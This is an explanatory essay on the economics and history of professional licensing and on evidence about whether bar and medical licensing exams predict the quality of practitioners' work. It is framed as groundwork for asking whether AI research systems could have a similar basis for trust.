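# Professional licensing and self-regulation as a basis for trust, and whether AI research systems could have an equivalent

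## What problem are professional licenses meant to solve?

A profession is an occupation with specialized training, controlled entry, a code of conduct and some power to govern its own members. Medicine, law, accounting and engineering are the standard examples. Most countries require a license, meaning legal permission, to do at least some of this work. Licensing also extends far beyond these professions. In *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation*, a study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Cox and Foster (1990) counted more than 800 occupations licensed by at least one American state.

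The usual justification for professional licenses is that clients depend on practitioners whose work they cannot judge. Users of AI research systems (AI models that use tools to carry out research tasks) are in a similar position, so it is worth asking which parts of professional regulation, if any, made it reasonable to rely on human experts.

### The expert whose work nobody can check

A man with months of back pain sees a surgeon, who studies a scan, recommends fusing two vertebrae, and operates. Six months later the pain is gone, but the patient still does not know whether he needed the operation, because backs often recover on their own. If the pain had stayed, he would not know whether the surgeon had made a mistake or the case had been hopeless.

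A town council that orders a footbridge, for example, cannot follow the engineer's calculations or see the steel once the concrete has set. Ten years of safe use is little evidence that the safety margin is adequate, because the margin matters when a crowd fills the bridge in a high wind, which may happen in year thirty or never. If the engineer was too cautious, the only sign is that the council paid for more steel than the bridge needed.

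Economists call services such as surgery and engineering credence goods, because the client cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. A restaurant meal is an experience good, because the diner can judge it after eating it. The client of a surgeon or an engineer runs two separate risks. The expert may lack skill, or may use it for his own benefit, for example by recommending the operation that pays best. A bridge also endangers people other than the client, and most of those it could kill had no part in choosing the engineer.

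The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in medicine, without using the term, in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). He traced nearly every unusual feature of the medical market to uncertainty. A patient cannot test a treatment before receiving it. Severe illness is too rare for patients to learn from repeated trials, as grocery buyers do. Patients are also buying mostly information, which is hard to shop for because a buyer who knew enough to value it would already have it.

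Arrow then imagined a world with perfect insurance, in which a patient could insure against failing to recover and so in effect pay by results. Such a patient would have no reason to care that the doctor knows more than he does. Nobody sells that policy, partly because an insurer who sees a bad outcome cannot tell whether it was avoidable. Arrow argued that a relationship of trust takes its place. The patient hands over decisions he cannot make, and the physician takes on an obligation to use his knowledge for the patient. Doctors signal that they accept this obligation by behaving differently from salesmen. They do not advertise or compete openly on price, and they treat some of the poor for free. Strict entry requirements are meant to reduce the patient's uncertainty about the quality of what he is buying.

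Arrow's argument explains well why patients want to trust doctors, but it is much weaker as evidence that doctors deserve the trust. He assumed that when a market fails, society will to some extent notice the gap and build institutions to fill it, though he granted that they do not always succeed. The economist James C. Robinson, in a passage that the Cato Institute reproduces, pointed out that the decade of Arrow's article also produced the classic attacks on the idea that patients must rely on their physicians' benevolence. Arrow himself recorded a narrower objection from a colleague, Reuben Kessel, that entry requirements guarantee that a doctor was once trained but not how well he performs as medicine changes.

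### How hidden quality empties a market

Trust is one remedy for a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show how such a market can fail. He assumed that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners know their own car's quality but buyers do not, and that buyers would value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to change hands, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price *p*, only the owners of cars worth *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that car at only three quarters of *p*, so no car is sold at any price.

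The same thing can happen to a profession. Suppose half of its practitioners are good, worth $1,000 to a client, and half are bad, worth $200. Clients know the proportions but cannot tell who is who, so they pay the average, $600. Good practitioners can earn $700 in another job, so they leave. Only the bad ones remain, and the price drops to $200.

Suppose an exam passes 90% of the good practitioners and 20% of the bad, admitting 45 good and 10 bad. Their average value is $47,000 divided by 55, or about $855. That is more than the $700 that good practitioners need, so the good ones who passed come back. But the exam also cuts supply by 45%, from 100 practitioners to 55.

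| Situation | Good at work | Bad at work | Average value to a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone practises (does not last) | 50 | 50 | $600 |
| No exam, after the good leave | 0 | 50 | $200 |
| Exam passes 90% of good, 20% of bad | 45 | 10 | $855 |
| Stricter exam passes 60% of good, 2% of bad | 30 | 1 | $974 |

The exam can be quite crude and still work. If it passed 27 of the 50 bad practitioners instead of 10, the average value of licensed work would be exactly $700, just enough to keep the good practitioners. But even when only ten bad practitioners pass, they can charge up to $855 for work worth $200, because they hold the same license as everyone else.

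The case for the exam also depends on the $700 that good practitioners could earn elsewhere. If their next best job paid only $500, they would never have left, and the exam would take 45 practitioners away from clients even though the market had not collapsed. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger examined how far the case for licensing depends on what suppliers give up by staying in the trade. He agreed that hidden quality is a general problem, but his analysis implies that this "lemons" problem alone does not justify a license. When he assumed that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease, he found that quality need not be undersupplied and that licensing is not always desirable.

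Akerlof also listed other remedies, such as guarantees, brand names, and hotel and restaurant chains. These work poorly for credence goods, because a guarantee is useful only if someone can tell that the product has failed, and a brand name protects customers only if they can recognize a bad purchase and stop buying. Licensing screens practitioners before the sale and does not depend on the client's ability to judge the result, which is a large part of its appeal in medicine and engineering.

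### License, certification, registration

A license is the strictest of several ways to regulate practitioners. Under certification, the state or a private body protects a title that shows a qualification, but people without the title may still do the work. Registration is less strict still, since practitioners put their names on an official list, usually without proving that they are competent.

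Statutes do not use these words consistently. Rottenberg (1962), in *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, cites the Illinois Physical Therapy Registration Act, which let anyone practise physical therapy but allowed only people registered by the state to call themselves registered physical therapists. That is certification in the terms used here, despite the Act's title. The same occupation can also be licensed in one country and certified in another. American states license professional engineers, while United Kingdom law protects the title of Chartered Engineer and leaves most of the practice open.

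In the worked example, certification does better than a license. The 45 who fail the exam can keep working without the title. The five good ones among them leave anyway, since clients will pay untitled practitioners less than $300 on average. The 40 bad ones stay and charge $200, which suits clients who want something cheap and know what they are getting. Clients who want a practitioner who passed the exam can still hire one.

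An outright ban on unqualified practitioners needs a justification that the example doesn't provide. Arrow thought that whether to impose one should depend on how hard it is for consumers to choose unaided and how much a mistake would harm them. Cox and Foster give emergency care as a case where both are high, since a patient on a stretcher does not compare practitioners' titles. Bad work may also leave the client worse off than no work at all, as when a botched operation cripples someone. It may also harm people other than the client, such as a pedestrian on a bridge designed by a cheap engineer, even if the client's choice of engineer was informed.

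### Who sets the standard

Under self-regulation, members of a profession set its standards, admit entrants and punish misconduct, usually with powers granted by the state. Practitioners also often control state-run licensing boards, which grant, limit and withdraw licenses. About half of California's occupational boards must by law have a majority drawn from the occupation they oversee, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center critical of licensing.

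If clients cannot judge the work, officials without the training mostly cannot either, which leaves other practitioners to judge it. Sellers may also have their own reason to regulate themselves. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, Gehrig and Jost (1995) modeled suppliers of experience goods and found that they may gain by setting and enforcing their own quality standards, since one supplier's bad work hurts the reputation of all. This incentive weakens as the group grows and as its members become harder to monitor, so it is about weakest in a large profession that sells credence goods.

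Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) extended Akerlof's result to markets with hidden quality and treated a license as a minimum quality standard. Leland showed that such a standard raises welfare in some cases, although it is not generally the best possible solution. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, one condition that favors a standard is that quality costs little to provide, and Leland acknowledged that certification would probably do better. His best-known conclusion is that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

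The last row of the table shows why. In it, practitioners who have already passed choose the next exam and exempt themselves from it, as incumbents (people who already hold a license) commonly do. They choose a stricter exam that passes 60% of the good and 2% of the bad, which raises the average value of a newly tested practitioner to $974. From outside, this looks like a profession raising its standards, and in a sense it is. If the incumbents can share in the higher price, each gains up to about $120 per client. But fifteen more good practitioners end up in jobs where they produce $700 instead of $1,000, a loss of $4,500. Shutting out nine more bad ones doesn't make up for that loss, because in this example even bad work is worth $200 to somebody.

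Leland's result is a tendency in a model where the profession maximizes its own income. Healthcare Economist interprets the same model as allowing standards to be set too low as well as too high. Evidence is needed to tell whether real professions behave this way.

### What each part of the system is supposed to do

An exam tests only a person's skill on the day they take it. Professions combine exams with other safeguards that work in different ways, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

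Training is supposed to teach candidates, and the exam and license together are supposed to select among them. These functions are easy to confuse in practice. A long and expensive course may turn out better practitioners because students learned something or because weaker candidates gave up, and it may also keep out capable people who lacked the money.

The remaining parts deal mostly with practitioners' loyalty in the decades after entry. A code of conduct is supposed to hold practitioners to rules they might otherwise profit from breaking, such as a rule against treating patients who do not need treatment. Discipline by peers, up to loss of the license, is supposed to deter misconduct, but it can only deter misconduct that somebody detects, which is a problem when clients are the least likely to notice it. Fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in the interest of someone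 who depends on one's judgment, also binds practitioners, but it is owed to the particular client and a court can enforce it.

### Protection or cartel

The explanation so far has been that licenses exist to solve the client's problem. This is the protection account, and it rests on the reasoning of Arrow, Akerlof and Leland that without some guarantee of quality, good practitioners leave and clients suffer. It also matches how most people feel when they are ill. As Simmons (2018) wrote for Stanford's business school, the long training and hard exams that keep quacks out comfort anyone who must see an unfamiliar physician.

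The rival account holds that licensing is a cartel enforced by the state. By limiting entry, practitioners earn rents, meaning income above what they could get in their next best job. The best-known statement of this view is Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Friedman called the spread of licensing a "retrogression", in a passage that Scientific American's *License to Work* sets beside his praise for the destruction of the medieval guilds. He observed that plumbers lobby for the power to decide who may be a plumber, while their customers seldom do, and he doubted that the plumbers acted out of concern for their customers.

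In 1971 George Stigler, also at Chicago, extended this into a general theory of regulation. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A restriction may be worth thousands of dollars a year to each dentist but cost each patient only a few dollars, so the dentists are the ones who organize.

Arrow knew the monopoly argument and rejected it. He wrote that existing physicians no doubt like restrictions on entry, but that the public pressure needed to get them "must come from deeper causes". Stigler's mechanism is a fairly direct answer, because under it a small group can win a restriction with hardly any public pressure.

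Defenders of the cartel account also point to licenses that the protection account has trouble explaining. The Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022) updates Friedman with the example of New York, which requires 53 days of training to become a barber. A haircut is hardly a credence good, since customers can judge the result themselves, though hygiene is a partial answer. Murray Rothbard's *Power and Market* adds that the law rarely punishes unlicensed medical advice if it is given for free, even though free advice can injure a patient just as badly. That argument is weaker than it looks, because people tend to rely more on an expert they pay, and payment also gives the expert a motive to mislead.

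A more recent model challenges the protection account while accepting its premise that clients face charlatans. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, Berk and van Binsbergen find that a minimum standard lowers total welfare because it reduces the supply of skill. Information that helps clients tell practitioners apart has the opposite effect in their model, drawing more skilled people in. Charlatans even benefit clients somewhat, because removing them also removes competition and can raise prices, as Knowledge at Wharton explains in its account of the paper. The result conflicts with the worked example above because the two make different assumptions about who enters and who leaves. Theory alone will not settle which assumptions fit a given profession, such as surgery or barbering.

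The same license can both protect clients and serve as a cartel for practitioners. Akerlof warned that the institutions that repair a market with hidden quality tend to be large, and that concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own" can develop. High prices don't show which account is right, since the price in the worked example rises from $200 to as much as $855 without a cartel. Other evidence can distinguish them. If licensing protects clients, we would expect licensed work to be measurably safer or better, licenses to cluster where mistakes are serious and hard to see, and boards to remove practitioners who do harm. If it is a cartel, we would expect practitioners to be the ones who campaign for it, requirements to climb without any gain in quality, and discipline to fall harder on outsiders and price-cutters than on incompetent members.

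## How did medicine, law, accounting and engineering come to be licensed?

Practitioners campaigned for most of the laws that license doctors, lawyers, accountants and engineers, as the cartel account predicts. They could usually also point to a real danger to the public. The laws gave them anything from a protected title to the power to jail their competitors.

### Medicine

English physicians petitioned Parliament in 1421 to keep unqualified people out of medicine, blaming them for the "great harm and slaughter of many men". Parliament agreed in principle but did little. In 1511 it made bishops responsible for licensing doctors, because the Church had educated officials all over the country.

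London's physicians wanted to license medical practitioners themselves. Thomas Linacre, a physician to Henry VIII, and a few colleagues asked the king for a college, and Henry granted the charter in 1518. The College of Physicians could license anyone who practised medicine in London or within seven miles of it, and could fine and imprison people who practised without its approval. One of them was Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge but no license from the College. He sued, and in 1610 the judge Edward Coke ruled for him, partly because the College kept half of each fine and so could not be an impartial judge of the people it punished.

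By the 1850s about twenty British universities, colleges and guilds could qualify a doctor, each by its own standards. General practitioners had campaigned for decades for a single system. The Medical Act of 1858 created a national register and a council to keep it, so that "Persons requiring Medical Aid should be enabled to distinguish qualified from unqualified Practitioners". This was closer to certification than to licensing, because unregistered healers could still practice legally, though they could not sue for their fees or hold most public medical posts.

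American states went further. Most had dropped their weak early medical laws by mid-century, and doctors with orthodox training were competing with homeopaths, herbalists and graduates of schools that more or less sold diplomas. The American Medical Association and its local affiliates lobbied for new laws. West Virginia's law of 1881 required a doctor to have a degree from a reputable college, pass an exam, or have practised in the state for ten years, which was enough even without a degree. Frank Dent had practised for only about six years, and the state board rejected his degree, which came from a school of "eclectic" medicine in Cincinnati. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1889.

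Nearly every state had a medical licensing law by about 1900, before the Flexner Report of 1910 urged higher standards for medical schools.

### Law

A lawyer's license began as a judge's permission to appear in court. Around 1800, many American states required lawyers to complete a period of training, but over the next half-century several abolished the requirement because they saw it as a privilege for the well connected. Indiana's constitution of 1851 entitled every voter of good moral character to practice law.

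Bar associations led the return to stricter licensing of lawyers. New York City's lawyers formed theirs in 1870, when the Tweed political machine controlled several local judges, and the American Bar Association followed in 1878. Bar leaders pressed for longer study and for written exams. Courts kept the formal power to admit and disbar, but boards of lawyers increasingly ran the exams.

Alabama's bar association adopted the first state code of legal ethics in 1887, and the American Bar Association drew heavily on it for its Canons of Professional Ethics in 1908. Theodore Roosevelt had embarrassed the profession in 1905 by accusing its best-paid members of helping rich clients get around the law. The canons covered loyalty to clients and candor in court, and restricted advertising and soliciting. The historian Jerold Auerbach argued in *Unequal Justice* (1976) that these restrictions fell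 hardest on immigrant lawyers in small practices, who had few other ways of finding clients. The canons had no legal force until courts began to apply them.

### Accounting

Scottish accountants organized when they stood to lose work. Much of their income came from administering bankruptcies and trusts for the courts, and in the early 1850s London merchants were campaigning to remodel Scottish bankruptcy law along English lines. Accountants in Edinburgh formed a society and obtained a royal charter in 1854, and those in Glasgow followed in 1855. The charters let the societies examine and admit members, who called themselves chartered accountants. Anyone else could still keep books or wind up an estate, so the societies relied mainly on the title's reputation.

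New York created an American equivalent in 1896, after accountants' associations lobbied for it. The state's education authorities would examine candidates and award the title of certified public accountant, but accountants without the title could still practice. The law restricted the title to citizens and people who had declared their intention to become citizens, at a time when British chartered accountants were prominent in the New York trade. Examiners could also waive the exam for established accountants. Frank Broaker, who had lobbied for the law, sat on the first board of examiners and received certificate number one.

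### Engineering

Engineering licenses in the United States began in Wyoming, where Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903. Developers were rushing to claim water for irrigation, and they had to file maps of the streams and canals involved. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Professional Regulation*, untrained people drew many of these maps, and the errors made it hard for Johnston's staff to supervise the state's water. He and several colleagues wrote a bill to regulate who could claim to be an engineer or land surveyor, and it became law in 1907. The ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* gives mining permits as the trigger instead, but in both accounts the complaint came from the office that had to use the work. Johnston, who was not a neutral judge of a law he had helped write, later reported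 that the maps and plans had changed in character.

Wyoming's board did test applicants. The files in the Wyoming State Archives' *License Applications, 1907-1917* include each applicant's training, experience and test scores. Only three other states had copied Wyoming by 1917, according to the Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science*. The number had reached 28 by 1934, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Licensed Engineers for 100 Years*. By then engineers were organizing to promote licensing. David Steinman, a suspension bridge designer who founded the National Society of Professional Engineers, promoted it as the best way for engineers to raise their public standing. The society lists adequate pay among its early concerns, along with ethical practice.

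Texas acted after a gas explosion on March 18, 1937, at a school in New London, in the East Texas oilfield. *Explosion In School Building At New London, Tex., March 18, 1937* (Parker, 1937) reports that 280 pupils and 14 teachers died. According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *New London Texas School Explosion*, the school board had dropped its gas supplier earlier that year to save money and tapped a nearby oil company's waste-gas line. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it collecting in the basement.

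Ten weeks later the governor signed a law that prohibited anyone from practising engineering without a license. SNAC's archival catalogue entry *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers* attributes the law to public pressure, because people believed poor engineering was at least partly to blame for the explosion. But engineers had wanted a licensing law before the explosion. They had formed a state society in May 1936, and the Texas Society of Professional Engineers' *TSPE 90th Celebration* (2026) describes a strong effort to get a licensing bill into the legislature that met the following January. The law passed as Senate Bill 74, and the low number suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was filed early. Engineers in California had also sought licensing before a disaster. The legislature passed their licensing act in 1925, but a clerical error kept it from reaching the governor. A narrower law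 for civil engineers passed in 1929, a year after the St. Francis Dam collapsed and killed more than 400 people.

Licensing engineers was at best an indirect remedy for the New London school explosion. School officials had approved the gas connection themselves, according to the US government agency NOAA (2015). Texas also began requiring a warning odor in gas, which dealt with the cause much more directly.

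The governor appointed the new licensing board, and all six of its members were licensed engineers. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' own history, applicants did not have to pass an exam until 1992, and before that the board assessed their education and experience. The legislature exempted the employees of private industry in 1965. In 1981 it added three members of the public to the board and authorized the board to restrict competitive bidding.

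### Which occupations states licensed, and when

Four professions are too few to show a general pattern, and these four are among those with the best case for a license. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) uses a database of more than 250 occupations in the 48 contiguous states from 1870 to 2020. Carollo coded by hand when each state first registered, certified or licensed each occupation, working mostly from the text of the laws. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and was last revised in June 2026.

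Licensed occupations employed about 6% of American workers in 1950 and more than 20% by 2020. Job growth in occupations that already needed a license explains part of the rise, but without new licensing laws after 1950 the share would have reached only about 12%. States also eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with stricter licensing laws. A license that turns out to be a mistake is likely to stay, because states permanently repealed fewer than 5% of all the policies in the database, and many of those repeals, such as those for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the occupation had almost disappeared.

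Carollo and colleagues examined whether states licensed the occupations that could do the most harm. To measure risk, they combined ratings from O*NET, a US government survey of what jobs involve, into three scores. "Criticality" reflects how serious an error would be and how often workers make decisions on their own. "Interaction" reflects how closely they deal with the public. "Complexity" reflects how hard the skills are to learn, which stands in for how hard it is for a client to judge the work. On each scale the average occupation scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation.

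| Occupation | Criticality | Interaction | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.12 |
| Plumbers | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Barbers | −0.30 | 1.62 | −1.60 |
| Economists | −0.58 | −1.53 | 1.26 |

These ratings are recent, and people in a licensed job may rate it as riskier because it is licensed. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model to predict the scores from descriptions of each job's tasks, and applied it to official job descriptions from 1939 and 1977.

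Riskier occupations were more likely to require a license. In 2020, each additional unit of criticality or complexity was associated with a seven percentage point increase in the probability that a state regulated the occupation, and each additional unit of interaction with a nine-point increase. The associations were in the same direction in 1940 but weaker. States also tended to regulate riskier occupations earlier, starting with lawyers, pharmacists and physicians. Between 1900 and 1950 they began regulating steadily less risky occupations, and every state now licenses barbers, whose work scores below average on both criticality and complexity.

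This supports the view that licenses protect clients, at least as an explanation of where licensing started. But the scores measure how dangerous or difficult the work looks on paper, not how often clients were harmed or whether licensing reduced that harm.

### Competition and lobbying

The same researchers tested whether practitioners sought licenses when they faced more competition. They used earlier patterns of settlement and work to predict how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state. Comparing states by their actual number of immigrants would not answer the question, because immigrants may choose a state for reasons that also affect its laws.

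Suppose 100,000 Germans arrive over five years. If 5% of earlier German immigrants live in Wisconsin, and 0.2% of those in other states work as pharmacists, the method predicts ten new German pharmacists in Wisconsin. Adding up the predictions for every European country and dividing by the number of native-born pharmacists in the state gives a measure of the pressure on people already in the trade. A pharmacy bill in Wisconsin should not affect this measure, which changes with events such as wars and crop failures in Europe.

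For the period up to 1940, one extra predicted immigrant per native worker raised the probability of regulation by about 11 percentage points, and of a license by about 13. That would be a very large influx, and ten new pharmacists for every hundred natives, as might happen in the example, would add only about one point. The estimated effect was much smaller, though still positive, when the researchers counted arrivals over ten years. After a state regulated an occupation, the predictions became less accurate at forecasting how many immigrants entered it, which suggests that the laws kept some of them out. Many of the laws explicitly required citizenship or a command of English. Carollo and colleagues quote an accounting historian who thought that Wisconsin's 1913 citizenship rule was important in shielding American accountants from British ones.

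Their last test concerns lobbying. They collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including the four professions discussed here, and compared states that had an association for an occupation with states that did not yet have one in the same year. Within five years of an association's founding, the probability that the state regulated the occupation had risen by a little over 20 percentage points. The founding of a national association had no such immediate effect.

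Regulation was not already rising faster in those states before the state associations appeared, which makes it more likely that the associations caused the laws. But practitioners may have founded an association because they thought they could get a law passed. Maryland's nurses wrote in 1906 that registration had been the main early work of all the state nursing societies. In such cases, practitioners founded the association when they decided to seek a law, and used it to get one.

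The effect was among the strongest for accountants and absent for civil engineers. The American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and fought bills in several states, so professional associations do not always want licensing. The campaign in Texas came from a different society, whose purpose was to promote licensed practice.

### Why motives do not settle the question

In 1952 the Council of State Governments told a story, possibly invented, about some tradesmen who asked a governor for a licensing law. When he asked whether they hoped to protect the public or to create a monopoly and raise prices, their spokesman said they were "interested in a little of each."

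The economic model in the paper shows why the two aims are hard to separate. If a year of compulsory training makes each job worth $50 more to clients and costs new entrants the equivalent of $30 a job, the net gain is $20. If a second year adds only $10 in value and costs another $30, the net loss is $20. Existing practitioners who are exempt from the new rules gain from both years, because better work increases demand, the cost of training discourages newcomers, and both raise the price. They will campaign for the harmful second year as eagerly as for the useful first one, probably using the same argument about public safety.

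A selfish profession may therefore still ask for a good law. In the model, states regulate an occupation more heavily when clients value the training, even if politicians care only about contributions from the profession. So the finding that states licensed risky work first does not prove that legislators meant to serve the public. The finding about immigrants does not prove that the laws did harm either, since a rule that kept out British accountants could have come with an exam that improved American accountants.

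Good intentions aren't good evidence that a licensing law helped, either. The Texas legislators who voted for one after the New London disaster presumably wanted to prevent another, but the board they created went 55 years without requiring an exam. To find out whether such laws helped, we have to compare the work clients received with what they would have received without licensing.

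## Do entry exams and training requirements pick out better practitioners?

Most research on entry exams examines whether practitioners with higher scores do better work. It is harder to find out whether requiring the exam improves a profession, because people who fail never practise, so nobody can observe the work they would have done. An exam may rank practitioners accurately but keep out hardly anyone, because nearly everyone eventually passes. Requiring an exam may also be useful even if scores don't predict the quality of work among those who pass, since it may make candidates study or exclude a few dangerous ones.

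### Exam scores and patient deaths

Foreign medical graduates who want to practise in the United States must pass Step 2 CK, a test of clinical knowledge that is part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) compared the scores of 2,525 of these doctors with what happened to their patients. It covered 60,958 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure between 2003 and 2009, and adjusted for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and between hospitals.

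Each extra point on the exam went with a 0.2% lower death rate in hospital, and a difference of 20 points, about one standard deviation, with a 4% lower rate. These percentages are relative, so a 4% lower rate would mean 96 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 100. Norcini ran a foundation set up by the commission that uses the exam to certify foreign graduates, so the study came from an organization with a stake in the result.

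A later Pennsylvania study included American graduates. It covered nearly 200,000 hospitalizations for five common diagnoses, under the care of more than 1,750 family doctors and general internists (USMLE, *New Study*, 2023). Higher scores across the series of licensing exams were again associated with fewer deaths, and also with shorter stays. The researchers worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exams, and candidates' exam fees paid for the study.

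The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a blog post on medical education, makes nine criticisms of this study. It notes the conflict of interest and points out that nobody else has the scores, so others can't check whether the result holds under different statistical choices. In another study, 29 research teams made different statistical choices when analysing the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, and their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for those players to nearly triple the odds.

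The blog also objects to the study's design. The researchers left out doctors who called themselves hospitalists (specialists in hospital care) and patients who moved between hospitals. They credited each patient's outcome to one doctor, although a patient with a heart attack may also depend on a cardiologist, a radiologist and whoever is on call that night. The effects were also small. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a stay less than two hours shorter and about 5% lower odds of death. In the same model, patients of female doctors had 18% lower odds of death, which the blog takes as a sign that the adjustments missed other differences. And because hospitals use the scores to choose trainees, high scorers may simply have received better training.

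*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) avoided several of these problems. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists and 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. It compared doctors within the same hospital, so differences between hospitals cannot explain the result. The exam was the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification exam, which internists do not have to pass to be licensed.

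Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores had an 8.0% lower death rate in the first seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of leaving. About 3.5% of patients overall died within seven days, so the difference was about three deaths per thousand patients. At 30 days the relative difference was only 3.5%, but it still came to about three deaths per thousand because many more patients had died by then.

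Crediting each outcome to a single doctor is still a problem, though random errors in doing so usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one. Better training could also explain part of the association. According to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the lead author works for the board that sells the exam, and another author is at Harvard Medical School. The result is still the best evidence here that a written exam measures something that matters to patients.

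Supervisors had also rated these doctors on knowledge, patient care and professionalism at the end of training, but their ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had a death rate 2.7% higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, which could easily be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a death rate up to about 5% lower. Supervisors could hardly notice one extra death in 360 patients, and they may hesitate to give a poor rating to someone they work with every day. Self-regulation depends on practitioners being able to judge one another, but here a written test predicted outcomes better than ratings from people who had watched these doctors at work.

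None of the three studies measured what would happen without an exam. Norcini and colleagues concluded that their results support using Step 2 CK to screen doctors for a license. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on two assumptions. The pattern among doctors who passed must continue below the pass mark, and patients whose doctors are screened out must be able to see a better doctor rather than none.

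### Lawyers who never took the exam

American law provides a better test of the requirement, because many states once admitted lawyers without an exam. Under a "diploma privilege", graduates of certain law schools could practise as soon as they had their degree. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (Markovic, 2022) reports that Virginia introduced the first one in 1842 and that 32 states had one at some point. Law schools wanted the privilege because it drew students away from apprenticeships.

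The American Bar Association condemned diploma privilege in 1921. Bar leaders feared that states would extend it to the new evening schools, which taught many working-class and immigrant students. Some southern states later abolished it to keep out Black graduates. When Markovic wrote, Wisconsin was the only state that still had it, although four others had temporarily let graduates skip the exam during the pandemic in 2020.

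The main evidence that low bar exam scores predict later discipline comes from California. In *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, Anderson and Muller (2019) collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers. They had no individual bar exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission test scores at that lawyer's law school. They modeled how the chance of public discipline over a 35-year career changes with the estimated score.

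| Estimated bar exam score | Projected chance of public discipline over 35 years |
|---|---|
| 1330 (New York's pass mark) | 19% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1440 (California's pass mark at the time) | 8.8% |
| 1552.5 (average for people who pass first time) | 3.7% |

The figures for low scores are uncertain, and Anderson and Muller say the 19% could be nearer 15%. They checked the model using the month in which each lawyer joined the bar, since most people admitted in December had passed on their first attempt and more than half of those admitted in June had failed before. After adjusting for the mix of first-time passers and repeaters in each group, they estimated that about 3.8% of first-time passers and over 12% of repeaters had a disciplinary record after 35 years. This check does not rely on the law school estimates, and its results agree well with the model.

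Anderson and Muller do not claim that a low score causes misconduct. Graduates of less prestigious schools more often practise alone or in small firms, where they handle clients' money themselves and have little office support. Markovic cites a Connecticut study by Leslie Levin and colleagues, who had lawyers' actual grades and exam histories. Once they accounted for law school grades and school rank, failing the bar exam no longer predicted discipline. Anderson and Muller answer that grades and exam scores measure much the same thing. But if they do, the exam adds little information beyond what the degree already provides.

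*Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) compared lawyers admitted before and after Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia abolished diploma privilege, which had let some law graduates practice without passing the bar exam, in the 1980s. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers. Small differences appeared after that, and larger but still modest ones after two decades. According to Markovic, Rozema estimated that 3.9% of lawyers would be sanctioned within 25 years with the exam requirement, and 5.1% without it.

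Rozema accepts that the estimate covers the combined effect of the exam and other changes made at the same time. All four states also began requiring a separate test of professional ethics, and one tightened its checks on applicants' character. This is a stronger objection than Markovic's, which is that an effect of the exam should appear soon after people take it, not twenty years later. Hardly any lawyers receive public discipline in their first decade, whether or not they took an exam.

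A rough calculation also suggests that excluding weak candidates does not fully explain Rozema's effect. A national study that Markovic cites found that about 95% of graduates of accredited law schools eventually pass a bar exam. If the exam kept out the other 5%, admitting them would raise the overall sanction rate from 3.9% to 5.1% only if about 28% of them were sanctioned, which is well above even Anderson and Muller's projection for a score of 1330. If 15% were sanctioned, the overall rate would rise only to about 4.5%. So a low score can indicate a higher risk for one lawyer even if the exam requirement makes little difference to the profession. The rest of Rozema's effect, if it is real, may come from the ethics test or from what candidates learn while preparing.

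Wisconsin exempts graduates of its two law schools from the bar exam. Markovic examined 666 public disciplinary decisions there from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers admitted under the exemption made up 62.9% of the state's practising lawyers and accounted for 62.0% of the decisions. There were too few cases to reliably detect a difference of about 10% between the groups' discipline rates, but probably enough to detect one as large as Rozema's.

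This is good evidence that Wisconsin could excuse these graduates from the exam without much harm, but weaker evidence for abolishing the exam everywhere. The two schools are accredited, their graduates must take prescribed subjects, and most of them would presumably have passed. Anderson and Muller also point out that the exam discourages law schools from admitting many weak students, because those students would fail it. Without the exam, schools might admit more of them.

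### Why discipline is a weak measure

*Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) compared bar exam pass marks with lawyer discipline across up to 48 American jurisdictions from 2013 to 2018. It found no relationship between a jurisdiction's pass mark and its number of complaints, formal charges or sanctions. The study's funding went to Monterey College of Law, which its local newspaper had described as leading the campaign for a lower pass mark in California. The state's supreme court lowered the mark from 1440 to 1390 in 2020, before the researchers submitted their findings.

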